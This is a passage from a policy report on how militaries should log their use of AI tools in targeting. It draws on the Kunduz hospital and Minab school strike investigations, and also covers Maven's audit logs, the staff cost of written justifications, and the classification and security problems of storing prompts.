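Gillibrand's bill attaches approval to an "application" of AI, defined as a use, so one approval could probably cover a series of models that do the same job. If each new model needed a new signature, staffs would always be using old ones, because under secretaries are busy and new models come out often. But an approval that covers several models wouldn't show which one was running, so a log of the model version becomes more important.

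Logging can also change what people write. An analyst who wonders whether a family lives in the warehouse might ask the tool to look for signs of one. If she knows an investigator could later read the question and ask why she went ahead, she may not type it. The record would then be less complete, and the staff might miss a useful check.

Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal, and the HALO Act would extend whistleblower procedures to people who work with military AI. Both would protect people who make complaints, but an analyst who types a doubtful question into a chatbot hasn't made a complaint. California's law provides that an AI draft isn't the officer's own statement. Congress could similarly provide that a question put to a model isn't evidence of what the analyst believed. The protection would have to be narrow, because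 investigators would still need to use the prompt to establish what information the staff had.

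## What the Kunduz and Minab strike investigations needed from the record

Most of the Senate bills call for records that would let someone review a strike afterwards. Two American strikes help show what a reviewer needs. In October 2015 a gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and investigators reconstructed the mistake almost minute by minute from recordings, e-mails and logs. In February 2026 missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and the Pentagon still hasn't published what its investigators found.

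The Kunduz strike happened years before military staffs began using language models, but the investigators had much the same task as in the warehouse case. They had to find out what the people who approved and carried out the strike knew, and why they didn't know the rest.

### What the Kunduz recordings showed

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. The gunship was supporting American Special Forces, whose Afghan partners were heading to a government compound the Taliban had taken. The crew mistook the hospital for the compound, which was about 400 meters away, and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The attack killed 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), which investigators finished five weeks after the attack,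 gives a death toll of at least 30.

Major General William Hickman, whom the command brought in from outside Afghanistan, led the investigation. His team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of documents, according to U.S. Central Command's public summary (CENTCOM, 2016). The most useful evidence was probably the gunship's recordings of its video, its radio calls and the crew's conversations.

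The crew had received the right coordinates from the ground controller, a soldier who directs aircraft by radio. But the gunship was circling far out to avoid a threat from the ground. The distance made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates seemed to point to an empty field. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital. Later the gunship moved directly over the city, and a sensor operator entered the coordinates again. This time they led him to the correct building. He wanted to verify "that we are 100% sure that this is the correct compound". The navigator answered "Copy", but then gave the controller only the result of the first attempt, saying that the coordinates had led to an open field.

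Nobody passed on the second result, so it isn't in the calls between the aircraft and the ground. Investigators learned of it from the recording of the crew's internal conversation, in which one member had the right answer and the others didn't act on it. Similarly, the first draft of the warehouse memo included the survey's age, but a shorter draft left it out.

The recordings also contradicted the ground force commander, who authorized the strike. He said he had believed the Afghan convoy was stopped under fire about 600 meters from its target. The gunship's video showed the convoy about 9 kilometers away, near the airfield and not under fire, and tracking data also placed it there. Investigators called his version "internally inconsistent, implausible, and contradicted by other available sources". Without the video, they would have had little evidence against his account, since he had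 been in combat for days and could easily have misheard where the gunfire was coming from.

At 6:47 p.m., more than seven hours before the attack, headquarters e-mailed the crew a file showing the hospital's location. If the crew had opened it before the strike, their mistake would have looked far worse. But the aircraft's data link had failed, and an investigator who checked the computer found from the time stamp that the e-mail had arrived on the afternoon of October 4, the day after the strike.

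Other messages showed that at least 35 people had received the hospital's coordinates by e-mail. The military's official no-strike database had listed the hospital for almost a year. Phone records and statements showed that an MSF employee called a special operations headquarters at 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes after the first shot, and that the gunship kept firing until about 2:38.

Investigators also needed the original audio. The first transcript attributed one garbled call, made seconds before the gunship opened fire, to the wrong speaker. The team corrected the error by listening to the recording again, which they couldn't have done if the command had kept only the transcript. Similarly, if a staff deletes a chatbot session and keeps only a summary, investigators can't check the summary against the original.

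Reviewers need to examine even a good recording carefully. Hours after the strike, an officer reviewed the gunship's recording with his lawyer and concluded that the crew had followed the correct procedures. Hickman's team had the same recording, as well as the e-mails, tracking data and witnesses, and concluded that the crew had not.

### What was missing at Kunduz

The investigators found far fewer records of how headquarters had planned the operation. They found no written mission order from the two higher special operations headquarters, which had given guidance by phone and in one video conference. The approved plan was a set of slides that mentioned risk once. It covered 24 hours, but the mission lasted four days, and nobody documented a new assessment during that time. The investigators received no risk worksheets or running staff estimates.

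The investigators could therefore conclude that the headquarters had managed risk badly, but they had little evidence of what individual staff officers had considered. An empty file does not show whether an officer weighed the danger to civilians and accepted it or never thought about it.

The investigators also had trouble with the information from Afghan forces. The commander received the target's description orally, through an interpreter, and after several interviews the investigators still couldn't determine one detail of what he had been told. The published version redacts that detail.

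Machines had automatically saved most of what survived, while most of what was missing would have had to be written by busy people. This is a good reason to have the software save prompts and sources. Requiring tired analysts to write notes about their use of AI would probably leave the same gaps as the risk worksheets did.

### What followed for those involved

Commanders took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 service members, one of them a general. The measures included removal or suspension from command, reprimands, counseling and retraining. Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* that none faced a court-martial.

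The military concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it didn't call the strike a war crime, because none of them had known the building was a hospital. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan had said the attack might amount to one. The recordings are the crew's best evidence on this point, because they show the crew discussing the building for more than an hour as a prison or an enemy post and never as a hospital. A log of an AI exchange could protect an analyst in the same way, by showing that she had asked about civilians or that her own draft had included a date.

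The command also trained more than 9,000 people on the rules for using force. Aircraft now carry the no-strike database when they take off, so crews no longer depend on an e-mail reaching them in flight.

### What each part of an AI record would be worth

Most parts of an AI record had a rough counterpart at Kunduz, which gives some idea of their value to an investigator.

The list of retrieved sources would probably be the most useful to investigators. The central failure at Kunduz was that the crew did not have the hospital's location, although it was in a database and dozens of inboxes. Investigators could establish this only because they knew what the crew had received. In the warehouse case, only the tool's log records which reports the model received.

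At Kunduz, the counterpart to earlier drafts and human edits was the difference between what the sensor operator saw and what the navigator passed on. The navigator's message was already wrong when he sent it, but nobody could have discovered that from the message alone.

The commander's request was the equivalent of the prompt. His controller asked the crew to "soften the target", and one crew member wondered whether that meant they should shoot. The wording helped investigators show that the commander, although he cited self-defense, wanted an attack before the Afghan troops arrived, which he had no authority to order. The controller also read out the commander's initials, as the procedure required. Like the signature on the warehouse memo, the initials showed who had approved the strike but not what he had been thinking.

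A model identifier would be less useful on its own, but it could explain why the same prompt gave different results. If a prompt produces a date one month and omits it the next, an investigator needs to know whether the model or its settings changed. Similarly, the same coordinates led the crew to two different places because the aircraft had moved, and an investigator who didn't know its position might have blamed the coordinates.

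A log of an analyst's chatbot session would usually reveal less about her thinking than the Kunduz recordings did about the gunship crew's. A crew has to talk to work together, so the recorder captured their doubts, but an analyst working alone with a chatbot can have doubts without typing them.

### What is known about Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds. The school stood next to an Iranian military building. Iranian authorities reported at least 168 deaths, according to The National. Bloomberg later reported that at least 123 children were killed.

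In the first weeks, even responsibility for the strike was in dispute. President Trump said he had seen nothing to confirm that American forces were responsible, and suggested that another country was to blame. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, apologized for what he called "a terrible, terrible mistake". By the summer, news organizations were treating the strike as American, as in 95.5 WSB's headline *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), although the administration remained silent.

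The explanations so far come from press reports. In July, *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), an article in the Bosnian newspaper Dnevni avaz, reported that senior American commanders had knowingly ignored warnings in key databases that the intelligence was out of date. In September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes included flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relayed their account in a partisan newsletter under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The title overstates their account, because AI was one of several causes they gave, and the Pentagon hasn't published a conclusion.

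The U.S. military has confirmed very little about the Minab strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In July the Pentagon and Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was still open. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), and doesn't appear to have released them in early December.

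### What Congress asked, and what the companies said

In March, 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking him to publish the inquiry's findings and explain what role AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations" during the campaign. They also asked which Palantir tools, such as Maven, the military had used to plan its attacks. A day earlier, 46 Democratic senators had demanded a swift investigation.

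Members also wanted to know whether a person had verified the target. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, two Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee gave different answers about strikes in general. Rob Wittman said a human always made the decision to use a weapon. Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman, said Congress didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes, and added, "I'm not looking for detail like that."

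The Pentagon doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may well be true, but the denial is strong evidence only if someone searched a complete log and found nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened or whether there was no log to search.

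The military had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude together with Maven to plan strikes in Iran. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). If the company that built the model doesn't know, investigators can't count on it for a record of the model's use, so the department has to keep one.

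### Which records could settle the disputed facts

The table lists each open question about Minab with the records that could answer it. It assumes that the command kept a normal target folder, which outsiders can't confirm.

| Question | Record most likely to settle it | Would ordinary targeting records be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missiles hit the school, and did they hit where the planners intended? | Launch logs and the aim points in the strike plan | Yes |
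| How old was the intelligence? | Dates on the database entry and the images | Yes |
| Did commanders ignore warnings that it was old? | The database's log of warnings, and the approval messages | Yes, if the commanders saw the warnings directly |
| Who verified the target? | Names and times in the vetting file | Yes for the name, only partly for what that person checked |
| Did AI select, rank or describe the target? | Maven's audit trail, with the prompts and outputs | No |
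| Did Claude play a part? | The model identifier on each output | No |
| Did AI help with the legal determination? | The prompt, the model's draft and the lawyer's changes | No |
| Did the staff rely too much on AI? | Retrieved sources and edit histories for many targets, plus interviews | No, and an AI log alone wouldn't settle it either |

Ordinary records could answer the first three questions and part of the fourth, which are also the questions that matter most to the families and to a lawyer judging the attack. If a commander read a warning that the entry was years old and approved the strike anyway, investigators could establish that without reading any chat logs. People who want AI logs in the official record shouldn't present Minab as a case that only those logs could solve.

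The logs would help most in explaining why old information went unnoticed. "Outdated intelligence" could describe at least three failures. The military may have had nothing newer. It may have had newer images that the software's search missed. Or the software may have found an image or report and summarized it without its date, as the model did with the warehouse survey. The intelligence archive could show whether newer images existed. An investigator would need the list of retrieved sources and the model's output to tell the other two failures apart. A command would fix the first problem by collecting more intelligence, the second by repairing the search, and the third by changing the model or its instructions.

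The same applies to the warnings. If the database displayed a warning on the commander's screen, its own log may be enough to show what he saw. If an AI tool read the database and gave him a summary, the summary could have left the warning out, and it would then be unfair to say he "ignored" it.

A name in a vetting file proves only that somebody approved the target, not that anyone verified it. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. An access log showing that the reviewer opened a recent image of the site would be better evidence of verification than a signature. If the log showed that the reviewer opened only an AI summary, the investigator would know that nobody had checked the image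 at that stage.

"Overreliance on AI" is the vaguest of the officials' explanations and the one that most needs a log. It could mean that the software proposed the wrong building, or that the software worked correctly but staff skipped a check that analysts used to make. Officials may also find it more comfortable to blame software than a commander or a staffing cut. Records from many targets would help test the claim. If analysts regularly corrected the software's suggestions but missed this error, that would suggest a single lapse. If they almost never changed anything on a day when the campaign was striking hundreds of targets, the process was probably at fault.

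Investigators who found a relevant prompt might no longer be able to rerun it on the same model, because the department had stopped using Claude by October. A delay could also lead to the loss of logs if a tool deletes its history on a fixed schedule and no one ordered the command to preserve them.

### Whether secret records produce accountability

Someone who has followed the Minab inquiry could reasonably ask what a better record would achieve. The Pentagon employs the people who might be at fault and holds the records, and it can classify those records, investigate itself and publish nothing. On this view, the Pentagon would learn more about its own mistakes from a complete log, but the public would learn nothing new.

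Kunduz partly supports this view. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, appointed the investigators, approved their report and decided most of the discipline. He rejected several of their general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike and replaced their general recommendations with his own. The published version blacks out the investigators' original recommendations, the times of most events before the attack, and the names. MSF received a two-hour verbal briefing the day before publication but couldn't read the report until it was published. The Defense Department refused calls for an independent inquiry.

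Still, the Kunduz records had effects even while they were secret. They gave investigators grounds to reject a commander's account of his own decision, and they exposed the missing e-mail, a problem the command then fixed. They also made a later disclosure possible. In December 2015 a requester asked Central Command for the full investigation under the Freedom of Information Act (the request is O'Connor (2015), in *DWB Investigation*), and in April 2016 the command posted the redacted report in its online reading room for such requests. It isn't clear that the request caused the release.

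Minab is much better evidence for the objection. The Kunduz report became public almost seven months after the strike. Nearly nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had published no findings, despite letters from 166 members of Congress in March and further demands in July. Better logs wouldn't have forced it to publish. Investigators have presumably read many of the relevant records already, but the public knows their conclusions only through officials who chose what to tell reporters. Readers can't check those accounts, and a newsletter can present one of several causes as the whole explanation.

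Rogers's remark points to a related problem. A congressional committee can see classified material that the public can't, but only if its members ask for it. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle than it has been in the Minab case if an inspector general or a committee were required to read a sample of AI logs.

The objection is right that records don't produce accountability by themselves, but that is a poor reason not to keep them. An official can release a file ten years late, or a new Congress can subpoena it, but neither can happen if a tool deleted the log after 90 days.

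The department could also disclose more without releasing its logs. When Campbell ordered the Kunduz investigation, he required an unclassified summary that would stand alone, and the published report contains one. A similar summary for Minab could state, in one page, whether AI contributed to selecting the target, which company's model the staff used, how old the newest image was, and whether a person examined that image before the strike. Some of these answers might reveal a little about how the military chooses targets, but the department has already talked publicly about using Maven. The school no longer needs watching, so the image's age is unlikely to help an enemy much.

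## Tempo and classification in the Maven Smart System

Any logs that could show what part AI played in the disputed strikes in Iran would come mainly from the Maven Smart System. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to CSIS. At that speed, writing even a short reason for each target takes up staff time. A complete log of what analysts asked the software would also be among the military's most sensitive files. Staff time and secrecy are better reasons to limit the record than storage, since text costs little to store.

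### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to analyze drone video with software. The *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Office of Inspector General describes computer vision that finds, tags and tracks objects and people in video and still images. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines this feed with many others. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites.

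Computer-vision models find possible targets in live footage and put a yellow box around each. When a user selects one, the software shows which nearby aircraft or other forces could strike it, and the time, distance and fuel involved for each. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. In Iran, Maven also proposed attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

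Palantir added language models through a separate software layer, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through this platform. The platform includes assistants and document tools, and it lets analysts build small automated functions without writing code. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

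A log of prompts would therefore cover only part of what the software contributed to a strike. An investigator would also need the original detection, the image it came from, and the list of strike options the user saw.

### Vendor, official and independent claims

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from outside researchers Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people in 2022 to do work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war in 2003. The comparison is based on exercises and measures staff numbers, not how often the targets were right.

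Official claims are larger and harder to check. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which the Pentagon's AI chief prepared for a House subcommittee in May, credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran. It says they cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere it says that synchronizing targeting across Central Command's region takes hours instead of weeks, so the seconds presumably describe one step of the process. The statement doesn't mention logs or records.

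Palantir claims that Maven's user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. Official counts are roughly in line with that, rising from 20,000 in 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Company representatives told the defense publisher Janes that parts of the platform can run automatically once a person approves a target, with the software connecting sensor to weapon. According to Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, soldiers in trials gave that approval on a phone or tablet, which leaves little room for typing a reason.

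None of these figures shows whether Maven makes strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into Maven's early use in Somalia from December 2017, found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced the software. It found no evidence that Maven reduced the harm. The timing doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, and the performance of computer vision in 2017 is a poor basis for judging the language models of 2026. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still secret.

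### What Maven logs and who can read it

Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published a description of Maven's logs. The closest public guide is Palantir's *Audit logs*, which covers Foundry, the company's commercial data platform. Company documents that CSIS reviewed describe Maven as "powered by the Palantir Platform", so Maven's logs may work similarly, but the military could have set them up differently.

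Foundry's log records who took an action, what kind it was, when it happened, and which files or systems it involved. Entries use fixed categories, such as loading, exporting or deleting data, and the current format doesn't allow free-form text. The fixed categories make it easy to find, for example, everyone who exported a file on a given night. The documentation warns that logs can contain users' search queries, but doesn't make clear whether they contain the full text of a prompt or the model's answer.

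In the invented warehouse case, a log like this might record that the analyst opened three reports and then ran the drafting tool, but not what she asked it to write. Capturing the text isn't technically hard, since civilian products already do it. UiPath, which sells office automation software, automatically records what one of its tools sends to a language model and what the model returns. Administrators can view the entries for 60 days and export them to keep them longer.

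Foundry's customers control who reads their logs. A user needs a special permission to export them, and Palantir advises limiting access to qualified administrators with a need to know. An administrator can set an exported copy to delete its entries after a fixed period of up to 730 days. Each organization's export covers only the actions attributed to that organization, and Palantir doesn't usually attribute the actions of automated service accounts to any organization. If Maven's AI agents run under such accounts, a command that exported its log might not get a record of the agents' actions.

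A Palantir executive, Louis Mosley, told the BBC that responsibility for how the technology is used lies with the company's military customers, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline. By the same reasoning, it is up to the Pentagon to decide what Maven saves. It should at least save the model's name with each output, because administrators can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

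Official oversight has revealed little about the logs. In February 2026 the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NGA finished a joint evaluation of Maven, but DoD OIG lists the report as classified, with no redacted version. In an unclassified summary, NGA OIG credits the agency with significant progress in bringing Maven into its work, but found that it lacked a formal process for prioritizing and standardizing Maven's AI capabilities. The summary doesn't mention logs. The inspectors set out to assess how well the agency had integrated and fielded Maven, so they may not have examined the logs.

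### How long a written reason takes

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Writing a reason for each target, at two minutes each, would take about 33 staff hours. In a 20-person cell like the one in the Army exercises, each person would spend 100 minutes a day on these notes.

Twenty people working 12-hour shifts provide 240 staff hours a day, or a little over 14 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. The notes would take about a seventh of that time, and three more people would replace those hours. A cell of 23 would still be far smaller than the 2,000 people of 2003.

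The 86-second average also makes the work sound more rushed than it probably was. Staffs work on many targets at once, and planners usually list the targets for a war's opening strikes well in advance, so they could write many of the notes weeks earlier. In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Stanley gives a slower rate over a longer period, with 2,000 munitions used on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. If that count includes the first day's thousand, the rest came at about one every four minutes.

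A two-minute delay to write a note matters most when the target is about to move. A mobile missile launcher might leave while an officer is typing, so a commander would reasonably want the note written after the strike.

Automatic capture adds almost no delay because the software saves the prompt, sources and output while the analyst works. But it doesn't save people's reasons, such as why the lawyer softened the sentence about civilians in the warehouse memo. The BBC reports that analysts have warned that Maven's use leaves little time for "meaningful verification" of its output, and a log can't show how staff spent the time they had.

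### Whether having to write a reason improves the decision

The best evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial in 47 American primary care practices. In one group, software asked doctors to type a reason when they prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections. The reason went into the patient's record, and if the doctor left the box empty, the record showed that the doctor had given no justification. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in the prompted group fell from about 23% to 5%. It also fell in the control practices, but only from 24% to 13%. A follow-up found that the prompted group's rate rose again to about 10% in the year after the prompts stopped.

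Grizzle and colleagues (2007) found much less encouraging results at six Veterans Affairs medical centers. Prescribers there had to enter a reason before overriding the most serious warnings about drug interactions. In 53% of cases the system still recorded "no reason provided", and the researchers rated only 20% of the responses as clinically useful.

The antibiotic prompt concerned one kind of decision, for which doctors usually had a clearly better option, and colleagues could read the answer. The Veterans Affairs prescribers overrode nearly 300,000 warnings of many kinds in a year. A targeting cell that had to explain 1,000 targets a day would be more like the prescribers. Its staff would probably end up writing stock phrases such as "valid military target, sources reviewed". They could also ask a language model to write the reasons, and it would produce a different, plausible one for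 every target. That would be worse than an empty box, because a reader would take the text as evidence that someone had thought about the target.

The timing of the note also matters. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), reviewing psychology experiments, concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right. A note that an officer writes after the strike may help an investigator, but it can't improve the decision and is likely to be defensive.

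Designers can also make users think before they see the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as having them make their own choice first. Participants followed wrong AI advice less often than when the software simply explained its recommendation, but they gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. The task was choosing food ingredients, so the results are only a rough guide to targeting, though they suggest that busy staff would try to get around such a feature.

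### Notes for only some targets

A command could log everything automatically and ask staff for a written reason only in selected cases. The table assumes 1,000 targets, a 20-person cell and two minutes to write each reason. It also assumes that staff override the software on 5% of targets and that another 10% are high-risk, for example because the latest report on civilians is old.

| When staff must write a note | Notes a day | Staff hours | Minutes per person |
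|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When they override the software | 50 | 1.7 | 5 |
| When they override it or accept high-risk advice | 150 | 5 | 15 |
| The same, plus a random tenth of the other targets | 235 | 7.8 | 24 |
| For every target | 1,000 | 33.3 | 100 |

Asking for a note only when staff override the software takes little time, but over a long shift it would push analysts toward agreeing, because anyone who doubts the software has to spend two minutes explaining why. Requiring notes for high-risk advice reduces the problem, and the random sample reduces it further because an analyst can't be sure of avoiding a note by agreeing.

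The software should decide which targets are high-risk, because an analyst in a hurry has a reason not to label them that way. It could check the age of the newest report on civilians, the distance to the nearest school or hospital, and whether the model's text leaves out a date that its source contains. The 10% figure is a guess. In a crowded city, most targets might meet these conditions, which would create almost as much work as writing a note for every target.

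A specific question would work better than an empty box marked "justification". If the tool had required the warehouse analyst to enter the date of her newest report on civilians before showing her a draft, she would have had to find the survey. The date takes a few seconds to type, and an inspector can check it against the source. The lawyer's change to the model's sentence would count as an override, so he would have had to explain it too. The investigator would then have learned whether he knew about the survey.

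Staff could also record their reasons aloud. A 15-second recording for each of 1,000 targets would take about four staff hours, or 12.5 minutes for each of 20 people. Stock phrases are harder to reuse in speech than in writing, where staff can paste them. The voice recordings from Kunduz were also some of the best evidence the investigators had.

### How a prompt becomes classified

A prompt has to carry the classification of whatever is in it. If an analyst pastes in a sentence from a secret report, the prompt is secret, and so is any answer that repeats the sentence.

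This is called derivative classification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines it as restating or "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and marking the new text to match. A person can do this without the authority to classify information originally. The order does require the person responsible to be identifiable, so the analyst has to answer for the marking even when a model wrote the text. She can't mark it correctly unless she knows which reports the model used, so the list of retrieved sources is useful for security as well as for investigations.

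When a document's classification comes from more than one source, federal rules already require a list of those sources on or with the document. The list shows where the classification came from, so it could omit sources an investigator needs. If the drone report and the informant's report were secret and the old ground survey was unclassified, the memo's list could leave out the survey, even though it was the only report that mentioned civilians.

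The department also expects staff to mark each paragraph to show which parts are classified. People already find this difficult. In its report on the Signal chat about strikes in Yemen, DoD OIG (2025) recommended that Central Command review its classification procedures and, if needed, issue new ones so that staff mark portions properly. A command that has trouble marking ordinary documents is unlikely to mark thousands of chat exchanges correctly, and will be tempted to give the whole log the highest classification that any part might need.

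A log can also be more sensitive than any of its entries. Under the executive order, the government may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. Suppose three officers at one headquarters ask a chatbot about the depth of a harbor, the time of moonrise next week, and the weight limit of a coastal bridge. Anyone could look up the answers, but someone who saw all three questions could infer that the headquarters is planning a landing.

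### Effects on investigators, allies, courts and declassification

An investigator needs clearance for everything in the file she opens. If a command stores the warehouse exchange in a log that also covers a closely held program, she may have to wait for access to that program. Alternatively, a security officer may have to extract the exchange for her, which means someone inside the command chooses what she sees. Software that files each exchange separately, with its own classification marking, would avoid much of this.

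Disclosure rules are a further barrier for allies. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that several NATO members use Maven and that Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026. If a Polish aircraft hit a building that an American cell had nominated, Polish investigators would want the American log. An American disclosure officer would first have to remove anything that the United States doesn't share with Poland. If Poland had supplied the informant's report, the Americans would normally need Polish consent before publishing it. According to CSIS, Maven includes a tool for handling foreign disclosure requests, with a policy library that uses a language model. The tool could speed up the disclosure officer's work, though it was designed for sharing intelligence rather than for investigating strikes.

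Courts can use classified material, but with difficulty. In a criminal case, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows a judge to approve an unclassified summary in place of the original. In a civil suit, the government can keep evidence out by claiming that it would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case. A judge can review one exchange and its three sources in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to assess a claim that a whole log is dangerous because of what its entries reveal together.

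A combined log also stays secret for longer, because one sensitive sentence can delay the release of everything stored with it. A document with several classified sources keeps the longest period of secrecy that applies to any of them, and each agency whose information it contains normally has to review it before release.

Disclosure of the joint evaluation of Maven was uneven. The Department of War OIG's public listing for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* withholds the report's single recommendation as classified. The NGA's inspector general published an unclassified version of it, which calls for a formal documented process to integrate and field Maven's AI. The classified text may contain more detail, but the gist could evidently be made public.

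AI might reduce some of this work. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program that uses AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind the program, outdated procedures had caused "dysfunction". A model could propose a marking for each exchange as the tool saves it, while the sources are still attached. An official would still have to check at least a sample, because marking an exchange too low exposes a secret and marking it too high keeps investigators from reading it.

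### The risk of storing a force's questions in one place

A stolen list of approved targets would show an enemy what a force planned to hit, but stolen prompts would also show what its officers didn't know, which options worried them, and which targets they had rejected. Maven makes such a theft more valuable because, according to Defense One, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

The thief could be an insider. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from networks she was authorized to use. A store of prompts with similarly open access would be vulnerable to the same kind of leak.

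Deleting logs quickly would limit what an enemy could learn from them, which is a reasonable argument for short retention. But prompts are most useful to an enemy in the days before an operation, when the tool probably has to keep them so that staff can continue their conversations. A year later they reveal much less about current plans, although they may still identify an informant. A command could therefore move older logs from the working system to a more restricted archive instead of deleting them.

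It could also divide the archive into separate enclaves, so that someone who broke into one command's logs couldn't read another's. But searches would be slower. If engineers discovered that one model version tended to drop dates, each enclave's staff would have to look for affected memos separately.

An entry that gives a report's number and version instead of a copy reveals less, and the original stays under its own protection. Storing references doesn't protect secrets that the analyst typed into the prompt or that the model repeated in its answer, and a list of report numbers can still show what interested a headquarters.

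An inspector general's staff with the right clearances could read a sample of logs inside each enclave, without moving them, and publish a short unclassified finding. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a June notice, cites the office's legal authority to access the people and materials it considers necessary. The notice opened a check on whether officials had acted on earlier AI recommendations, including the one about Maven, but it doesn't mention prompts or logs.

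Congress could require more regular checks. In a book reviewed in Lawfare, the law professor Ashley Deeks calls national security AI a "double black box" because the software is hard to understand and the agencies using it work in secret. She proposes a statute to restrict high-risk uses, reports to Congress like those on covert action, and a joint congressional committee on AI. The reviewer thought reporting to Congress would be an improvement. A committee that received such a report could ask for the log behind it.

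The law that created the inspector general's office lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as an inquiry into targeting might, if he decides that national security requires it. The inspector general must then notify Congress within 30 days, so members would at least learn that he had blocked the inquiry, even if they never saw the logs.
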